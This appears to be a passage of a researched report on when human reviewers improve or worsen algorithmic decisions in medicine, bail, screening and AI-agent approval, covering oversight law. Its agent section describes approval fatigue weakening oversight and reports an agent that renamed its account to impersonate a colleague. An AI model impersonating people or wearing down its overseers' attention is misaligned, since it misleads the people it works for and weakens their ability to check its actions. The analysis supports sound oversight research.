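The advice to judge the process instead of the result has an exception. In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those judged only on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. But forecasters soon learn whether they were right, while a company doctor or a bail judge often never does, and an organisation can't judge reviewers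 on results that nobody measures.

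## Trials and field studies of people reviewing algorithms

Researchers can more easily measure what a reviewer adds when the reviewer is checking software, because they can compare the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. The combination achieves synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Many experiments never test the algorithm alone, so they can show that AI improves people's work but not that people improve the AI's.

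### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

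The statistic g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size, and it lets researchers combine results from tests that use different scales. Suppose people average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the AI averages 79, and people using the AI average 75. Using the AI improves people's scores by 0.5 standard deviations, but they still score 0.4 standard deviations below the AI alone.

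The benchmark is demanding because it uses whichever of the two did better in each experiment, whereas an organisation has to choose between them beforehand. Picking the higher of two uncertain averages also makes the benchmark look slightly better than it is.

The results vary widely. I², which estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 93% for the gain over people alone and 94% for the loss against the better of the two. The experiments covered many tasks, systems and kinds of participant, so the averages are a poor guide to what will happen in a particular court or hospital. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments out of 54, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

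AI agents did nearly all of the meta-analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, as did an AI model from another developer. The second model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it checked for them. With a sample that small, up to about 10% of papers could still contain wrong figures, and the two models may miss the same errors. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, possibly because journals published fewer of those with disappointing results.

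The same team had reached a similar result two years earlier in a review done by hand. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse.

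One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice on it is good. Someone worse than the AI is less likely to spot its mistakes and more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If so, synergy will become harder to achieve on any task where AI overtakes people.

### Whether the experiments were fair to people

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the research behind the 2024 meta-analysis, which they count as 74 studies. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of these. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

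Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without this feedback. Positive numbers mean that the combination did better than the better of the two alone:

| | With feedback (95% interval) | Without feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results where the AI explained its advice | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

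The only clear result in the table is the loss when people got explanations without feedback. Explanations may make all advice more convincing, including wrong advice, unless people can find out which explanations to believe. However, the estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test this directly.

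Whether it is unfair for an experiment to withhold feedback also depends on the job. Mammogram readers get regular feedback, but bail judges and insurers' doctors often don't, so an experiment without feedback is more realistic for them.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame a poor result on human bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best answer from the information provided. That participant would need to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's advice relates to the outcome, and how the researchers will score each kind of mistake. Of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

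One of their examples is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Suppose the AI correctly estimates a 30% chance of delay. If booking a delayed flight loses three points and passing up an on-time one loses one point, booking loses 0.9 points on average and not booking loses 0.7, so the person shouldn't book. If both mistakes lose one point, booking loses 0.3 on average and is the better choice. Participants who don't know the scoring have to guess it, and the researchers may then mistake a sensible choice for a biased one.

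This objection applies mainly to explanations of why combinations do worse, since a participant who misunderstands the goal still lowers the score. It may also apply to real workplaces. An insurer that never tells its doctors how to weigh a wrong refusal against a wrong payment has given them a similarly underspecified task.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

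When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to something they believe is AI, not how they use a real product. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes and so do less damage overall, but its accuracy might also make doctors less watchful.

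Frequent agreement with an algorithm isn't proof of automation bias. To measure the bias, researchers would need to know how often people agree with the algorithm when it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that officials in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it expects to reoffend actually do, but if it flags few prisoners and is usually right about the rest, officials should still agree with it most of the time.

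People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct advice. In the face-matching experiment, participants overrode at least 14.5% of the machine's correct verdicts. In a study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use a chatbot diagnosed written cases no better than doctors who couldn't, although the chatbot alone did better than either group.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, including that one. Wrong advice usually made doctors less accurate, although they accepted it less often than right advice. In two studies, experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and 12 used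 simulated AI.

Training that makes reviewers more suspicious of all advice only lowers their threshold for overruling it, so they will correct more of the machine's errors but also overturn more of its right answers.

### A heart-sound aid that kept getting worse

Organisations often expect the human in the loop to notice when a machine breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 German-speaking participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

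The researchers then lowered its accuracy in stages. It was right on 90% of the first 10 recordings, 60% of the next 10, 50% of the next 10 and none of the last 10. For the last 10, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Many researchers recommend the second arrangement because it makes people examine the evidence for themselves.

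In the first stage, the AI was right 90% of the time but participants' final answers were right only 81% of the time, so they must have overturned at least 9.5% of its right answers. In the last stage, the AI was always wrong. The same participants corrected it 58% of the time but also accepted some of its wrong answers.

In the last stage, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 by a rough calculation), so the trial is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

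Participants who answered first examined the evidence. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second stage onwards unaided answers were more accurate than those given with the AI's help. But participants became less confident in their initial answers, and often gave up correct ones when the AI disagreed. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

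A hospital could still have detected the failure by recording how often those initial answers differed from the AI's, even if each doctor put the change down to their own mistakes. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings if it is 90% accurate, on 50% if its accuracy falls to 50%, and on 75% if it is always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures.

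The trial was small and artificial. In practice, doctors can examine the patient, and a system is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline might give doctors more time to notice it, or it might be harder to see.

### When people can adjust a prediction

People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answer. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test from nine facts about each one. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it.

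Of the participants who couldn't adjust the model's recommendation, 66% chose to use the model. The share was seven percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when people couldn't make adjustments (p = 0.04).

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed 63% of the algorithm's recommendations, so they weren't simply approving them. But they were slightly less likely to change a recommendation that was badly wrong (60%) than one with a smaller error (64%), and when they did change the badly wrong ones, they made smaller changes. The researchers conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

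The participants had the same nine facts as the model, so they had no way to tell when a teenager with an ordinary profile had done unusually well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with no extra information may add only noise, but it provides little evidence about monitors who know something the model doesn't. The loss was also small, and an organisation might accept it if allowing adjustments persuaded staff to use a model that was much better than their own judgement.

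### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges have information that a risk score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether this information improves judges' decisions, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

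Lenient judges release more people, so more of their defendants are likely to miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. To avoid penalising leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, and 15.6% of them had committed misconduct, the judge's discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match it on this measure, however many they chose to release.

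Judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the data don't show whether those people would have committed misconduct if released. This is called the selective labels problem. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly all defendants with low scores. The researchers compared misconduct among these defendants across judges who released fewer or more of them, then extended the trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released them all.

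"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that bail judges' overrides of an algorithm raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest for defendants with similar recorded facts, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

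Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less likely to release other defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows a fall of up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such fall.

The study can estimate what share of judges improve on the score, but it can't reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with an average of about 600 cases each. A court therefore couldn't use this study to decide which judges should be allowed to override the score.

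The findings also depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Without using the random assignment of cases, the researchers could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also assumed the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. The results were similar when they counted only new violent crimes, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges had different priorities. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so judges who question defendants at length might do better or worse.

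In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, giving a judge a risk score didn't detectably change the number of mistakes. Angelova and colleagues instead compared judges who already had the score with the algorithm alone. The results are compatible, because judges may gain little from a score and still do worse than they would by following it.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which bail judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges have less to lose from a mistake when they can put some of the blame on the recommendation.

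Public pressure can change how judges use a score without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates barely changed.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

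The strongest evidence in favour of combining people with AI comes from a Swedish screening trial, in which the AI helped to decide how much human attention each case received. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomised about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI, which is the standard method. In the other, the AI first gave each woman a score from 1 to 10:

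- If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the mammograms.
- If the score was 10, two radiologists read them.

The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. A person read every woman's mammograms, so the AI never cleared anyone on its own. The new method cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten women had only one reader.

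| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, so the gain didn't come just from a lower threshold.

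The gain in the third row is in the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at or between screenings. For the AI group, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Because women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer, but doctors diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and both kinds raise the percentage.

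Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better test, because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. They were 12% less common with AI, or about 11 fewer women in a group of 53,000. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse on this measure, and it did, but the reduction could be due to chance. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, still sees a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers found at screening were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

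The trial can't show synergy, since no group relied on the AI alone. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the women from the benefit of marking the images. Other evidence suggests that the human readers still mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found in past records. If the Swedish trial was similar, about one in eight of these cancers would have received a lower score and gone to a single radiologist, who would have had to catch it. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

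In another arrangement, the AI acts as a third reader, and the two radiologists don't see its result. If its score is high enough, the case goes to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist was concerned. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in which this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. The arrangement stops the AI from influencing the first two readings, but two radiologists still have to read each case.

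The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy when people and AI did different parts of a task (p = 0.031). The researchers tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests, so this result is only a reason to run more trials like the Swedish one.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, and may ask its user to approve a long series of small decisions along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this wears down the abilities the user needs to oversee the agent. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

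Mitchell and colleagues also expect longer-term damage. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and suggest a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user's approvals may train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely.

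Much of the paper's evidence about agents is anecdotal, such as programmers' accounts of having to "babysit" an agent's output, though it also cites some early studies of how developers supervise coding tools. Other studies it cites concern different work. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but that doesn't measure how well anyone catches an agent's mistakes. The vigilance experiments make approval fatigue plausible, but mammogram readers kept finding cancers through 200 cases, which suggests that it isn't inevitable.

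Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan that is still changing. Authorising those actions is harder than judging search results, but only a study over time could establish whether people get better or worse at it with practice.

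A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer also approves most requests when few are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A careful reviewer who stops 15 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 10 of the others approves 97.5% of requests, close to the 100% of someone who approves everything. Their correction rates, meaning the share of harmful requests they stop, are 75% and zero.

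One of the paper's proposals is to measure this directly by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the number falls, the organisation could give the reviewer a break or move them to other work. It could also check whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving as many as before. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

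The paper also suggests reducing the number of requests. An agent could act without asking within clear limits, or finish a unit of work and present all the changes together. Users could also record their own view before seeing the agent's, which is close to the method that failed in the heart-sound trial. The paper collects these suggestions from other research and doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

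Reviewers would also need to see the right information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake usually came about a fifth of the way through, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs.

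They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who saw only its latest update would have learned that it was waiting for Alex. They could have found out why no answer was coming by reading the earlier steps.

Such contradictions are easier to find when the reader knows that the run failed. The study had no human reviewers and left out successful runs, so it can't show how many of these mistakes a person would have caught at the time, or how often that person would have stopped an agent that was working correctly.

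## Deciding where a person belongs in a high-stakes decision

A reviewer puts some wrong decisions right and turns some right ones wrong, so the value of a review depends on how many of each there are to begin with. Let e be the share of proposed decisions that are wrong, c the reviewer's correction rate and w their wrongful override rate. Missed mistakes then make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and new mistakes make up (1 − e)w:

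error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they create:

ce > (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong proposals and overturns 5% of right ones. The results for 1,000 cases depend on how good the proposals were:

| Proposals that are wrong | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Error rate after review |
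|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 16% |
| 8% | 32 | 46 | 9.4% |
| 1% | 4 | 50 | 5.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. The break-even error rate is e = w ÷ (c + w), which is 11.1% for this reviewer. If a system's error rate is lower than that, the reviewer makes it worse. To improve a system that is wrong 1% of the time, someone with the same correction rate would have to overturn fewer than 0.4% of its right answers. For the 1,000 proposed refusals in the first section, review would reduce the mistakes only slightly, from 130 to about 122.

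The rule treats c and w as fixed, but a reviewer who knows that proposals are rarely wrong can lower both by demanding stronger evidence before overriding. In theory, a reviewer who overrides only when a mistake is more likely than not will never increase the number of errors. The face-matching experiment showed that people find this hard even when they know how accurate the system is.

### Costs, delay and pressure

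The two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm. If letting a wrong proposal through costs A, overturning a right one costs B, and reviewing a case costs k, review is worthwhile when:

ceA > (1 − e)wB + k

Suppose 8% of proposed refusals are wrong, a wrong refusal does $500 of harm to the patient, and paying an invalid claim wastes $100. For every 1,000 cases, the reviewer above prevents $16,000 of harm by correcting 32 wrong refusals and wastes $4,600 by overturning 46 correct ones. The review increases the number of errors but is still worthwhile if it costs less than $11.40 a case. Former Cigna executives put the cost of a full review by a nurse and a doctor at a few hundred dollars. At that price, review would cost far more than it saved unless the insurer could pick out the refusals most likely to be wrong.

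The cost k includes the harm from waiting. All 1,000 patients wait for a decision so that 32 can have theirs corrected. The delay may matter little for a bill that arrives after the test, but it could matter a great deal for someone who needs treatment.

Now suppose work pressure halves the correction rate to 20%. When 20% of proposals are wrong, the reviewer corrects 40 mistakes and creates 40, so the organisation pays for a review that doesn't change the error rate. When 8% are wrong, the error rate rises to 11%. But a hurried reviewer may approve more proposals of both kinds, right and wrong, in which case w also halves and the review still reduces an error rate of 20% to 18%. An organisation that knows only that its reviewers are rushed can't tell which of these is happening.

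### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer with the same skill who judged each case afresh would reduce the 16% error rate in the table's first row to 13.8%. A second reviewer who always deferred to the first would leave it at 16% and double the cost. Adding more independent reviewers would bring the error rate closer to 11.1% but never below it, because at that point each reviewer creates as many mistakes as they correct.

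The organisation can also have both people judge the original proposal, and either let one person overturn it alone or require both to agree to overturn it. The first rule catches more mistakes than the second but also reverses more correct proposals.

| | Error rate when 20% of proposals are wrong | Error rate when 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 15.0% | 11.9% |
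| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 17.0% | 7.0% |

When 8% of proposals are wrong, either reviewer alone would make decisions worse, but requiring both to agree before overriding a proposal would make them better. These figures assume the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Real reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, as the fingerprint examiners did, so the true differences would be smaller. If the second reviewer copies the first, all three rows are the same.

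### Questions to ask about the post

An organisation rarely knows c and w before it appoints someone, but it can ask whether the post gives a person a reasonable chance of doing well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which rules out being exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly.

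A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still add nothing if they have only the information the system has. The Zurich students who adjusted a model's predictions using the same nine facts as the model made the predictions slightly worse. An organisation should therefore be able to name the information the reviewer will have that the software lacks, such as a patient's notes or a defendant's answers to questions. If it can't, the reviewer may still catch mistakes in how the system handled the facts, but a second piece of software might do that more cheaply.

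The time available should match the task. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. The workshops explored what people wanted from the work, so they aren't evidence that the preferred methods catch more mistakes.

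People with formal authority to override a system may be unable to use it in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Where changes were prohibited, even advisers who knew a person well could not correct a mistaken result.

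The reviewer should also have no stake in the answer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, many staff responsible for checking these notices processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

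Reviewers can hardly learn when to trust a system if they never find out which of their overrides were right, though Sterz and colleagues don't include feedback among their conditions. Organisations can sometimes provide it, for example by telling company doctors how appeals against their refusals ended. But when a judge detains someone, there may be no way to find out whether the decision was right.

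The answers to these questions also depend on what the person is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its mistakes, and achieving synergy with it. Someone who takes over needs to know what has been happening, so a person who has spent hours on other work is a poor backup even if they're an excellent judge of individual cases.

### Where to put the person

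The same person can be useful in one place and harmful in another:

| Placement | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | People have important information that no tested system uses | Noise, and no check on the person's own mistakes |
| Judging before seeing advice | Independent opinions are worth the time | People may drop a right answer when the advice differs |
| Reviewing flagged cases | The system can tell which of its answers are doubtful | Nobody sees its confident mistakes |
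| Auditing samples | The same mistake may affect many people | The finding may come too late for those people |
| Setting thresholds | The disagreement is about which mistake is worse | One bad choice affects every case |
| Hearing appeals | People know about the decision and can contest it | Many wronged people never appeal |

A reviewer who adds errors when checking every case can reduce them by checking only flagged cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong, and flags 200 as doubtful, including 60 of the wrong ones. A reviewer corrects 40% of the mistakes they check and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions. If they check only the flagged cases, they correct 24 mistakes and create seven, leaving 63. If they check all 1,000, they leave 94, because only 2.5% of the unflagged decisions are wrong and the reviewer would create more mistakes there than they corrected.

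Reviewing only flagged cases works only if the system flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it flagged 200 cases at random, only about 16 would be mistakes, and reviewing the 200 would slightly increase the number of errors. The EDPS warns that systems often can't assess the limits of their own ability, and that even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless it is designed to stop. Flagged cases may also be harder than average, which would lower the reviewer's correction rate. The Swedish mammography trial is encouraging because the AI's score did concentrate the cancers in a small group, but radiologists still looked at every woman's images.

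Asking people for a judgement before they see the system's advice preserves independent information, but in the heart-sound trial doctors often abandoned correct first answers after seeing the advice. An organisation could instead send disagreements to a third person. Suppose the system is wrong in 8% of yes-or-no decisions and the first person in 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 25% of cases, and the system will be right in 74% of those. The third person would therefore have to settle more than 74% of the disagreements correctly to improve on always following the system. That would be difficult, because the disagreements are likely to include many of the hardest cases.

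Auditors can find mistakes that the system made with high confidence and did not flag, if they choose cases at random. If an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no mistakes, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. An audit protects individuals only if the organisation then reopens similar cases. Appeals can help a particular person, but they give a poor estimate of how often the system is wrong.

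People who set thresholds decide, without seeing individual cases, how likely a defendant must be to abscond before a court detains them, or how many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer. A committee can take weeks over these questions and publish its reasons, while a tired reviewer settles them again in every case, often without noticing. But a committee's mistake affects every case. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% came out lower than teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

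The placements can be combined. An insurer could let software pay claims that clearly meet its rules, send every proposed refusal it marks as doubtful to a doctor who opens the file, audit a random sample of the other refusals, and offer an independent appeal to everyone it refuses. This would probably use less of the doctors' time than a genuine review of every refusal. The insurer would also have to admit that software had made some of the refusals, and many states' laws don't allow software to make medical refusals.

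### How to test a reviewer

Organisations often cite how many proposals their reviewers override, because this is easy to count. But the override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. It equals ce + (1 − e)w, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and w is the share of right proposals that they overturn. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong. A skilled reviewer who corrects 80% of them and overturns 1% of the right ones will override about 26 cases in 1,000, leaving about 14 wrong decisions. Someone who never reads the files could also override 26 cases, picked at random, and leave about 45. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, whether it is low or high.

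An organisation can learn much more by back-checking, as the Gujarat regulator did with its auditors. Suppose a reviewer has handled 1,000 cases, overriding 78 and approving 922:

1. Independent experts re-decide all 78 overrides without knowing what the reviewer did. They find that 32 were right and 46 were wrong.
2. They re-decide a random quarter of the approvals and find 12 mistakes, which implies about 48 among all 922.
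3. The original proposals therefore contained about 80 mistakes (32 + 48), and the reviewer corrected 32 of them, a correction rate of 40%.
4. The other 920 proposals were right, and the reviewer overturned 46 of them, a wrongful override rate of 5%.

This reviewer has raised the error rate from 8% to 9.4%. Checking only the approvals would have missed this, and so would an appeals system, if nobody appeals against a decision in their favour. The experts may still share the reviewer's biases.

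Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for AI agents, is quicker. The organisation should also plant some proposals it knows to be right, to measure wrongful overrides. It has to intercept all the planted decisions before they take effect. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices that a file lists the wrong body part may still miss a subtle misreading of the coverage policy.

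A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers correct errors. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The test may also overstate how well reviewers would do without it, because planting errors makes errors more common, and people find a larger share of common targets than of rare ones. The same effect is a reason to keep planting errors permanently, since doing so may help reviewers stay alert.

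Neither method accounts for the reviewer's effect on the staff who prepare proposals. They might take more care because a doctor will read their work, or less because they expect the doctor to catch mistakes. To find out, an organisation would need to compare whole processes with and without the review, ideally by assigning teams at random. Where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty, it might be able to do this only with files from old cases.

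### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Under Article 14, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

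These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that summer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The technical standards that should specify the requirements are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

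For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Either person can block the match, so this is the rule in which either reviewer can overturn. It suits cases where acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one, but it protects people only if the second reviewer doesn't know or doesn't copy the first one's answer.

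Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that need such decisions and decisions authorised by law. Even then, people can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes European guidance that the reviewer must be someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

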